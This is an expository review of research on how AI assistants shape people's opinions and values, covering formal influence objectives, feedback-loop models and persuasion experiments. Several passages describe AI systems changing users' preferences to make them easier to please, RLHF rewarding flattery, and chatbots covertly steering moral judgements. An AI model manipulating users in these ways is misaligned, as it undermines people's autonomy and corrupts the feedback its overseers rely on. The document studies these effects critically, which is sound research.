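In one formal model of influence, a transition function gives the probability that action *a*, taken in world state *s* with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to *s*′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function. In this model, a system influences a person if it makes her reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently wants never to see them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want always to see them. No single policy is best by both standards, so they call such cases normatively ambiguous. Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each given at the time of exposure. He rates the first exposure −100, but it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. After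 three exposures the total is +100, so a system that plans at least that far ahead will convert him.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
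| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her first views, and can still push her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the system | Does not allow for improvement beyond that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any influence on her forbidden | Often permits little except doing nothing |
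| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Weakens the system, and still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that version, and pursuing its goals can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

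Optimising for a person's initial reward gives the system no reason to make them easier to please later, but it can hold them to their initial preferences even when this harms them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the same objective will keep him one.

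ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, lets a system influence someone only when none of that person's possible selves would prefer that it had done nothing. A tutor may therefore teach a skill if the pupil would be glad of it both before and after learning it. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system cannot influence him.

These failures come from very simple examples, which prove that each objective can go wrong but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues suggest, though, that some current training methods resemble the riskier objectives. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to optimising real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is close to optimising final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, so flattery may earn higher ratings.

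They also assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how each action would change it. This strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when nothing is left to infer. The equations for Bob could equally describe someone whom the system helps change in a way most people would welcome. Similarly, knowing that true support in the survey was 40 per cent by the counterfactual baseline would not show which converts a later system should believe.

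### What would make the effect measurable

Estimating the assistant's effect is easier and mainly requires different data, most simply a record of who used an assistant. If the survey included this, it would show 50 per cent support among users and 40 per cent among non-users. If the two groups began with the same opinions, true support is 40 per cent, and the assistant converted 10 of every 60 opposing users, or one in six.

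The same figures could also arise if people who like the policy are keener on new software. In that case, the assistant might have changed nobody's mind, and true support would be 46 per cent. More detailed records, such as the conversations themselves, would help, but influence in them can run in either direction. Sometimes a user's opinion shapes what she writes to the assistant, and sometimes the assistant's reply shapes what she does next. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives a different stable causal pattern for each case, but no single pattern describes the data when influence runs both ways.

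Random variation in exposure would rule out the explanation about keen software users. Suppose researchers take people who would all have used the assistant and randomly prevent half of them from ever starting. The two halves should start with the same mix of opinions, so a later gap between 50 and 40 per cent must come from the assistant or from chance. With 1,000 people in each half, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, plus or minus 4.3. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.4. Here a larger sample does bring the estimate closer to the quantity the learner needs.

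Hold-out groups of this kind are difficult to run in practice, and second-hand influence can also bias the estimate. If contact with users raised support in the unassisted half from 40 to 45 per cent, the measured effect would be 5 points, half the real one, and the estimate of true support would be 45 per cent instead of 40.

Comparing users of different assistants can also help, especially once few people use none. Suppose people are randomly assigned one of two assistants, and support for a policy is 50 per cent among users of one and 35 per cent among users of the other. At least one assistant must be changing opinions. But we can't infer from the 15-point gap what support would have been without either, since one assistant might have raised it by 15 points or the other lowered it by 15. Data from an unassisted group, or from before people used assistants, could settle that. Without such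 data, the comparison would miss any effect the two assistants have in common. If each had raised support from 40 to 50 per cent, there would be no difference between their users.

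## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

The survey example covered a single round, in which an assistant changed some opinions and pollsters recorded the result. In practice, the process is a feedback loop. Developers train models on what people write and choose, the models change what people say, and developers train new models on the result. Several groups of researchers have written this loop as equations to see where it leads. The outcome depends heavily on whether everyone shares one model or each person has their own.

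### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people trying to estimate the same unknown number, μ. At each step, everyone measures μ again, with some random error. A person who relied only on her own measurements would average them, and the average would get closer to μ over time. Her precision, a measure of confidence equal to one divided by the variance of her estimate, would grow in proportion to the number of measurements.

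A person who takes her own measurements also consults a language model, which has combined everyone's current beliefs, including hers. She treats the model's answer as independent evidence, so she counts her own measurements twice. The model's update rule then treats her next answer as independent evidence, even though that answer already incorporates the model's output.

A trust matrix records how much weight each party gives to every other party's stated belief. A weight of 0 means ignoring it, and a weight of 1 means taking its stated precision at face value. In the main example there are *N* agents, of which one is the model and *N* − 1 are users who never talk to each other. The model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. If **p** lists the precision each agent has from its own measurements, and **q** the total precision it claims,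 then

**q**(*t* + 1) = **p**(*t* + 1) + W**q**(*t*)

where W is the trust matrix. The model adds up λ₁ times the precision of every user, and each user then takes on λ₂ times that total. One round trip therefore multiplies the precision already in circulation by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the echo fades, new measurements dominate, and everyone's belief approaches μ. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time. Random errors in the earliest measurements then determine where beliefs settle, and later evidence carries too little weight to correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs have zero probability of converging on the true value when the product is above 1. In their simulations, beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

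The threshold looks easy to cross. With 101 agents, trust above 0.1 in each direction is enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If trust is 0.2 in each direction, each round trip multiplies old evidence by 4, and ten round trips multiply it by about a million.

The condition is harder to judge for very large groups. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. Training could have a similar effect on the model. If it averaged users' beliefs instead of adding up their precision, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would reduce to λ₂. The loop would then amplify itself only if people trusted the model's stated belief more than their own. Fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data may also counter lock-in, though Qiu and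 colleagues leave open how strongly.

The theorem also leaves open how wrong the final belief will be, since the proof shows only that the error never disappears. Users' errors in this model are independent and mostly cancel out, so a large group might lock in an answer that is close to the truth but held with far too much confidence. The outcome would be worse if one assistant had already pushed everyone's early errors in the same direction.

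### A simulation with opinions in words

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 agents who discussed four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

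In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" and then restated their beliefs. GPT-4.1-Nano was also the authority, and its information about the topic came from the agents' beliefs. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored every belief from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents' beliefs converged near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

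From the theorem, we would expect the agents to agree, but not on an extreme position. The prompts may be partly responsible, because they described the authority as having expertise and instructed the agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. The agents also received no new outside evidence, whereas the people in the theorem receive some at every step.

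The agents may have converged for a different reason. The theorem depends on confidence because beliefs spread according to their stated precision. But in the experiments in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups of language-model agents settled on shared answers just as often when they could not see each other's confidence. The majority mattered instead, and groups that started mostly wrong usually ended wrong. People may also behave differently from simulated agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-revision experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

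### When there is no true value to find

A belief can be false only if it concerns a matter of fact, and some questions about values do have factual answers. For example, the share of residents who would want a trial period for a cycle lane if no assistant had suggested one is a definite number, even if nobody knows it. If residents and models keep estimating that number from each other's answers, the feedback loop could lead them all to settle on a wrong figure.

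There may be no true μ for whether deliveries matter more than safer cycling. Qiu and colleagues say that in such domains a population may converge on harmful beliefs, citing slavery and racism as examples. The theorem doesn't establish this, because without a true μ nothing in the equations makes one resting point worse than another. The reflective baseline could supply a true value for each resident: what she would think after ideal reflection. But residents might still differ after reflection, and the theorem assumes one μ for everybody.

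The double counting would still matter, because it makes people more confident without giving them new reasons and draws their opinions together. On a factual question, losing disagreement is welcome if the group has found the right answer. But a value learner would lose information, because the disagreement was part of what it was supposed to learn.

In the theorem, people's private measurements remain accurate on average even after their beliefs have become wrong. The shopkeeper's nearest equivalent might be what she notices when a van cannot stop outside her shop. A learner with records of many such experiences might be able to avoid the echo. But the shopkeeper's letter and survey answer record only the opinion she formed from her experience and everything she had heard.

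### Personal assistants in a changing society

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each user her own assistant, which learns only from her. They represent values as positions in a space. *V* is the user's current position, *M* is the assistant's estimate of it, and *E* is the position best suited to current social conditions. The assistant updates its estimate by

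*M*(*t* + 1) = *M*(*t*) + λ(*V*(*t*) − *M*(*t*))

where λ is now the assistant's learning rate and has nothing to do with trust. Leaving out small random changes, the user's values follow

*V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + *w*(*E*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)) + α(*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)) + *s*(neighbours' average − *V*(*t*))

The weight *w* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, and *s* is how strongly the people around her influence her. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equation it measures how strongly the assistant influences her. Because *M* is a running average of her past values, the assistant pulls her current values towards her earlier ones.

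If social conditions change at a constant speed *v*, one user and her assistant eventually follow at the same speed, some distance behind. Without social influence or random changes, the distances are

user behind society = *v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*)

assistant behind society = *v*(α + λ + *w*) / (λ*w*)

assistant behind user = *v* / λ

The table uses the paper's default values for the learning rate (0.1), the user's learning weight (0.05) and the speed of change (0.002 per step). The default for α is 0.1. The other rows show the results with no influence and with a much stronger influence.

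| Assistant's influence (α) | User behind society | Assistant behind society | Assistant behind user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The last column stays the same because the assistant closes a tenth of its distance from the user at each step. To keep up with a user who moves 0.002 per step, it has to be 0.02 behind her. At the default setting, it also pulls her back by a tenth of that distance, or 0.002, so learning from her surroundings has to move her forward 0.004 per step for her to advance by 0.002. That learning closes 5 per cent of the distance between her and society at each step, so the distance has to be 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's pull.

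A developer cannot tell how much an assistant has influenced its user by checking how well it predicts her values. This is an inference that Tomašev and colleagues do not spell out. The prediction error is the same in all three rows, at 0.02. The counterfactual baseline compares her values with what they would have been without the influence, and by that measure the effect is 0 in the first row, 0.04 in the second and 0.20 in the third.

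She might not notice either. In the simulations, how likely she is to use the assistant depends on how closely it matches her, and at a distance of 0.02 the probability is 99.8 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because user and assistant can drift away from their surroundings together while she sees no reason to stop using it. Flattery makes the problem worse because the match then seems closer than it is.

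They also tested sudden changes in social conditions. After an extreme one, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants. They call this value lock-in, but in the equations for a single user it is a long delay, because the user always catches up if social conditions then stay still. With the default learning rates, the user's remaining distance eventually halves about every 14 steps without influence, every 32 steps with α at 0.1 and every 89 steps with α at 0.5.

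The delay could be harder to detect if institutions also follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues extend the model so that *E* moves towards the population's average values. If institutions respond at the same rate as users learn, society moves at half its original speed without the assistants' influence and at a third with it. The user would lag society by about 0.027 with the influence and 0.020 without it, so comparing her with society would miss most of the effect.

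All of these results assume that *E* is the right direction for values to move. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, for example if a society is abandoning human rights protections. In that case, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them. The equations measure how much the assistant slows changes in people's values, but not whether slowing them is good.

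### Shared and personal models

A shared model pulls people's values towards one another, so value data make the population look more uniform than it would otherwise be. A personal model pulls each person towards her own past values, which can preserve the differences between people but makes everyone's values look out of date. If society were changing in one direction, this lag would also bias everyone's data the same way.

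*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares shared and personal models of writing style. Each writer has a fixed preferred style but conforms to some extent to a model's style. The model may be shared and fixed, shared and repeatedly retrained on what writers produce, or personal, in which case it learns partly from its own user's writing and partly from everyone's.

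Suppose one author prefers to hedge 30 per cent of her sentences and another prefers 10 per cent. The shared model starts by hedging 50 per cent, and both authors move 60 per cent of the way from their own preference to the style of whatever model they use. With these invented figures, the paper's formulas give the following long-run results.

| Model | First author | Second author | Average | Difference |
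|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20 points |
| Shared and fixed | 42% | 34% | 38% | 8 points |
| Shared and retrained on both authors equally | 24% | 16% | 20% | 8 points |
| Personal, two-thirds from own user | 27% | 13% | 20% | 13 points |
| Personal, entirely from own user | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20 points |

In this example, retraining the shared model restores the correct average, because the authors' own average gradually replaces the model's original 50 per cent. A fixed model keeps pulling authors towards 50 per cent. The difference between the authors stays at 8 points whether or not the model is retrained. A learner could recover the original 20-point difference if it knew how strongly authors conform, but it could not infer that from the texts alone.

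Getting the correct average depends on authors conforming equally, carrying equal weight in training and never changing their underlying preferences. The equal difference for fixed and retrained models also depends on equal conformity. When Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors who conformed to different degrees, retraining the shared model reduced diversity faster and further than leaving it fixed. With personal models, the diversity score rose from 0.057 when all feedback came from the whole population to 0.171 when it all came from each author's own writing.

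Personal models do so well here because preferences never change, so tying someone to her past preferences does no harm. In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, where values have to keep changing, the same tie to the past causes the delay. Thejaswi and colleagues also study only style, and people could adopt the same phrases while still disagreeing about cycle lanes.

They also consider why authors would conform to the model's style. Conforming may make a text easier to read, but it also makes other authors less distinctive, and no individual bears that whole loss. In their simplest case, if the benefit of matching the model is 3, the loss from giving up one's own style is 1 and the value of standing out is 1, each author moves two-thirds of the way to the model's style, though moving halfway would be best for the group.

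How often developers should retrain an assistant depends on whether it is personal or shared. Tomašev and colleagues find that a personal assistant does less harm if it learns faster, because its model of the user is less out of date. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a shared assistant. In its model, people each start with one piece of evidence, learn from one another, and consult an AI system trained on the population's beliefs. If the system updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data reliably bring people closer to the truth than they would be without it. If it updates too fast, no range of weights does so across the social networks considered, because the system keeps training on beliefs it has just influenced.

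In this model, local systems, trained on people who are informative about a particular topic, improve learning at any speed. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. So a feedback loop can help people learn, but the model is about facts. Like the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, it can define improvement only where there is a true answer.

Many real assistants combine the two kinds of influence, because they can adapt to individual users but also share an underlying model and a developer's choices. Tomašev and colleagues examine this in an extension where the developer gives every personal assistant the same set of values. These values pull everyone towards a common point, even if people do not influence each other. An assistant might therefore hold the shopkeeper to her old view of deliveries while teaching her and her neighbours the same view of trial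 periods.

### How this differs from model collapse

Researchers already study another loop, called model collapse, in which models learn from text that earlier models produced. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), summarising 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues, describes how successive models gradually lose information about the real data. Rare material is especially likely to be lost. Suppose one letter in a thousand mentions a street's beekeepers, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 letters to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the beekeepers is 37 per cent. If that happens and later models train only on their predecessors' letters, they are unlikely to mention the beekeepers again.

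This can happen even if the residents care about the beekeepers as much as ever, because their views may be missing from the training data. The original letters would still record those views correctly, so keeping the letters is an effective remedy. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data at each round with adding new synthetic data to it. Error kept growing when they replaced the data, but soon levelled off when they let it accumulate. Training on some AI-written text therefore doesn't have to cause collapse, although *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that too much of it can still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

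The loop through people needs a different remedy. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, place it "one step upstream, in people", because models influence behaviour before anyone records it as human data. A developer could remove every AI-written sentence from a training set and pay people to write new ones without AI, but those people might still have formed their opinions with an assistant. Data from before assistants existed would not show what people would think today without them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also caution that there is not yet enough evidence to say how often people hand important decisions to AI.

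### Unmeasured parameters

The equations show which outcomes are possible, but how much they matter in practice depends on numbers that the modellers mostly chose for illustration. To apply the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, researchers would have to measure how much weight people give an assistant's opinion compared with their own, how much weight training gives each user, and how much of this double counting people correct. If users discount an assistant's agreement because they suspect it is repeating their own views, the product could fall below 1.

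Thejaswi and colleagues say that their settings are not estimates of how much writing styles converge. Their model needs figures for how far authors conform and how much a personal model learns from its user. The model by Tomašev and colleagues needs values for the assistant's influence and learning rate, the user's learning rate and the speed at which society changes. Tomašev and colleagues also use the same settings for everyone, although people and assistants differ.

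Even the length of a step is undetermined. At the default settings, the user is 40 steps behind society with the assistant's influence and 20 without it. If a step is a week, the assistant adds about five months to the time her values take to adapt. If a step is a year, the assistant adds two decades, and a model without births or deaths would no longer be a reasonable description. A developer could estimate an assistant's learning rate from the developer's own system, but estimating the assistant's influence requires evidence about people, preferably from randomised experiments.

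## Experiments on opinions, moral judgements and values

The models of the feedback loop required an assumption about how far an assistant moves its user's opinions. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning people to different kinds of AI help and comparing their opinions afterwards.

Most experiments of this kind test directed influence, in which the researchers set up a system to favour a position. They show how assistants could affect opinions. A few test undirected influence, in which the system has no position to favour. These come closer to the effects of daily use, since ordinary assistants seldom have instructions to take a side, and the argument about value data mainly concerns ordinary assistants.

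Researchers often report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 moves an average person to the 58th percentile of the comparison group, and 0.5 to the 69th.

### Writing assistants that take a side

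Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept or ignore its suggestions. One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for society, and the other group's had one to argue that it is bad.

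In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. This 10-percentage-point gap is as large as the invented one in the earlier survey example. The effect size was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 in the opposite direction for the critical one.

However, the conditions made it easier for the assistants to influence opinions. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistants strongly one-sided and chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views. They also measured opinions in the same short session, so the experiment did not measure how long the change lasted.

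Many participants did not notice the assistant's slant. Among those whose assistant argued against their view, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about 20 per cent thought it had influenced their argument. Participants' posts favoured the assistant's position from the first sentence. If a series of arguments had convinced them, the posts would probably have changed gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they see themselves write.

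The experiment also suggests that asking people about their earlier opinions may not recover them. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating one might have committed people to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had believed beforehand. Random assignment should have made the groups' answers about the same, but the assistants shifted those answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. If a learner asked the shopkeeper what she had thought before using an assistant, her answer might reflect the assistant's influence.

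*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in education. People who had used a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who had not. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

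Some participants read the same suggestions as static text instead of receiving them while they wrote. The text had less influence than the assistant, which suggests that working biased ideas into their own writing helped persuade people. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Science News reports a shift even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Those people chose not to accept any, though, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

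Warning participants about possible bias, either before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce its influence on their opinions. Developers therefore cannot count on such warnings to protect users' opinions. Survey answers used for value learning may also still reflect the bias, even when respondents knew about it.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

Neither of these experiments shows whether the change lasts beyond the session. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked participants for their ratings again after about two weeks. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 23. They rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They also rated how much punishment the person responsible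 for each act deserved.

After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating without revealing this aim. In the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven of the participants rated the acts a third time 14 to 16 days later. The table gives their average ratings. Only 26 of them had a conversation in which the chatbot argued for a stricter judgement.

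| Chatbot's aim | People | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (neutral topic) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These figures are weaker evidence of lasting influence than they look, because the direction in which the chatbot argued depended on each person's first rating. It argued for a stricter judgement if that rating was below 5, for leniency if it was above 5, and in a randomly chosen direction if it was exactly 5.

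Ratings chosen because they are low tend to be higher next time, and ratings chosen because they are high tend to be lower, even if nobody has changed their mind. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a woman's ratings of a teacher who hits a pupil's hand with a ruler vary around 5.5 from day to day. If she happens to give a 4, the chatbot argues for a higher, stricter rating, and if she happens to give a 7, it argues for a lower, more lenient one. In both cases her next rating will probably be nearer 5.5, so the chatbot will seem to have persuaded her.

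The steady average after neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because high first ratings falling towards the middle and low ones rising towards it would largely cancel. Teng and colleagues also calculate an overall persuasion index, but it has the same weakness. After a persuasive conversation, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction, usually towards the middle, as positive, but after a neutral one it counts only upward movements as positive.

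In a supplement, Teng and colleagues respond by dividing the neutral conversations by whether the first rating was above or below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had changed significantly only where the chatbot had tried to change them. This is evidence of a real short-term effect, though people could easily have remembered and repeated a rating from five minutes earlier, which would have hidden ordinary variation in the neutral group.

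Teng and colleagues' defence of the lasting effect is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings in the neutral group fell, which they attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it means that the gap between the groups narrowed. They do not report how ratings changed from first to third in persuasive conversations compared with neutral ones that began with similar ratings, so it is unclear how much of the difference remained after two weeks.

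The reported effect sizes are also doubtful. The largest one at follow-up is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the text, and both seem far too high. Average ratings rose by 1.48 points in the stricter condition, so an effect of 2.269 would require a standard deviation of about 0.65, but the reported standard deviations are 0.90 for the first ratings and 2.02 for the last.

The paper probably gives the standard deviation of people's changes in place of the effect size. Dividing 1.48 by 2.269 gives an effect size of 0.65. With 26 people, this fits the reported *p*-value of 0.008, which is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if there were no real effect. An effect size of 2.269 would have given a far smaller *p*-value. The same check works for the other changes in moral ratings, and all the effect sizes come out between about 0.5 and 0.8. These are still medium to large effects,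 but they are not good evidence for the abstract's claim that the influence grew over two weeks, and the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

Besides trying to persuade people, the moral chatbot made them think about the act for five minutes, while the neutral one talked about pets. Some people might have moderated their ratings after a balanced discussion, or after five minutes of thinking alone. A better experiment would randomize the direction of persuasion for every participant and include a discussion of the same act with no persuasive aim.

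The overall effect on punishment was much weaker. It was small immediately after the conversation and gone at follow-up. People who have come to see an act as less immoral may therefore still want it punished as much as before, and a learner with only their moral ratings could overestimate how much their values had changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence, although someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

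Other evidence makes lasting effects plausible. Teng and colleagues cite experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But a lasting effect is not always contamination. If the chatbot gave people accurate evidence that they would have wanted to consider, their new beliefs might count as an improvement under both the endorsed-process and reflective baselines.

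### How the Schwartz scale measures values

Opinions about social media or a particular act are narrower than values, which help people choose in many different situations. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values directly, using chatbots that had no position to defend.

They used a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Respondents read 57 short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A portrait might describe someone who wants others to admire what she achieves. The questions cover 19 values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle where neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite values tend to conflict.

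The values fall into four broad groups. Openness to change includes independence and new experiences, and self-enhancement includes achievement and power. Schwartz calls these two groups personal focus. Conservation includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence includes care for other people and for nature. These two make up social focus.

Some people give high ratings to everything. Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, so researchers subtract each person's average from her scores. Rahman and colleagues then calculate

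personal focus score = (4*O* + 3*E*) / 7 − (5*C* + 5*T*) / 10

where *O*, *E*, *C* and *T* are the adjusted scores for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The weights are the numbers of questions in each group. A score of zero means that personal and social values matter equally to someone, and a positive score means that personal values matter more.

This score measures priorities, so it can change even if no value has become less important to someone. If she rates achievement higher and leaves her other ratings alone, her average rating rises and her adjusted score for helping others falls slightly. A researcher has to check the original ratings before concluding that she cares less about other people.

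### Ten minutes with a neutral assistant

*Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation* (Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) gave some reason to expect that a neutral assistant would have no effect. In its experiment with 180 people, ideas written with a neutral assistant expressed much the same values as ideas written alone. However, the experiment measured the values expressed in people's text, not their attitudes.

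Rahman and colleagues recruited 200 adults in the United States and gave each of them three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where a partner wanted to live. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants answered a different third of the portraits in the values questionnaire. Nobody used AI for the first or the last dilemma.

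For the second, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The models had instructions to help participants think, without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

People who had talked to an assistant moved towards personal focus compared with the readers, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (effect size 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37). Most of the shift came from participants giving higher ratings to self-enhancement, meaning personal success and similar aims. Their ratings for concern about others hardly fell.

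By the end of the next task, the three differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Most participants finished the study in about half an hour, so the shift faded within minutes. Rahman and colleagues think that the conversations briefly made some values more prominent without changing people's underlying priorities. They cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change values, usually with small to medium effects. One 30-minute exercise still had detectable effects four weeks later, so reported values can shift for longer under other conditions.

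Because the control group also read text from an AI, the experiment measures the effect of conversation, not the whole effect of AI help. The difference from unaided thinking would be larger if the text also moved people towards personal focus, and smaller if it moved them away from it. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent on the dilemma may explain part of the shift.

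It is also uncertain why the shift went towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier research in which chatbots expressed values typical of Western, educated and rich societies, which tend to emphasise individual achievement. Their experiment did not test this explanation. A conversation about a job offer might draw attention to ambition whether a chatbot or a person leads it, so it would have been useful to include a human listener with the same instructions for comparison.

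All three assistants moved people in a similar direction, and Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Comparing users of different assistants would therefore not have revealed the change.

The participants did not become detectably more alike in which values they put first or in the advice they gave. This preserved disagreement is reassuring for value learning, but the average can still be wrong, because a whole group can shift in the same direction while its members stay as different from each other as before.

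The groups did differ in one way at the last measurement. Relative to where each group had started, the strength of people's priorities varied less among those who had talked to an assistant than among the readers. This was partly because the readers' value profiles had become more varied. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed people becoming slightly more alike in the values they put first.

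On average, participants rated all three assistants favourably, and their ratings did not reliably predict how much their values had shifted. A company that monitored only user satisfaction would therefore be unlikely to notice such a shift.

### A month of conversations

Most people use assistants repeatedly, and one long experiment comes closer to that pattern of use. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a study run with OpenAI in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

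Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The result depended on what the participants had talked about.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
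| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

The group that could discuss anything is closest to ordinary use. Its interest in talking to an AI grew significantly more than the non-personal group's, but its smaller decline in choosing humans did not differ significantly from the non-personal group's change. Almost nothing changed in the non-personal group, so a month of contact with an assistant was not enough to shift this preference, and the content of the conversations mattered.

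The study had no group without AI, but the non-personal group is a partial substitute because any change that affected everyone during the month, such as news about chatbots, should have appeared there too. The results are also uncertain because fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final analysis, and those who enjoyed talking to ChatGPT may have been more likely to continue.

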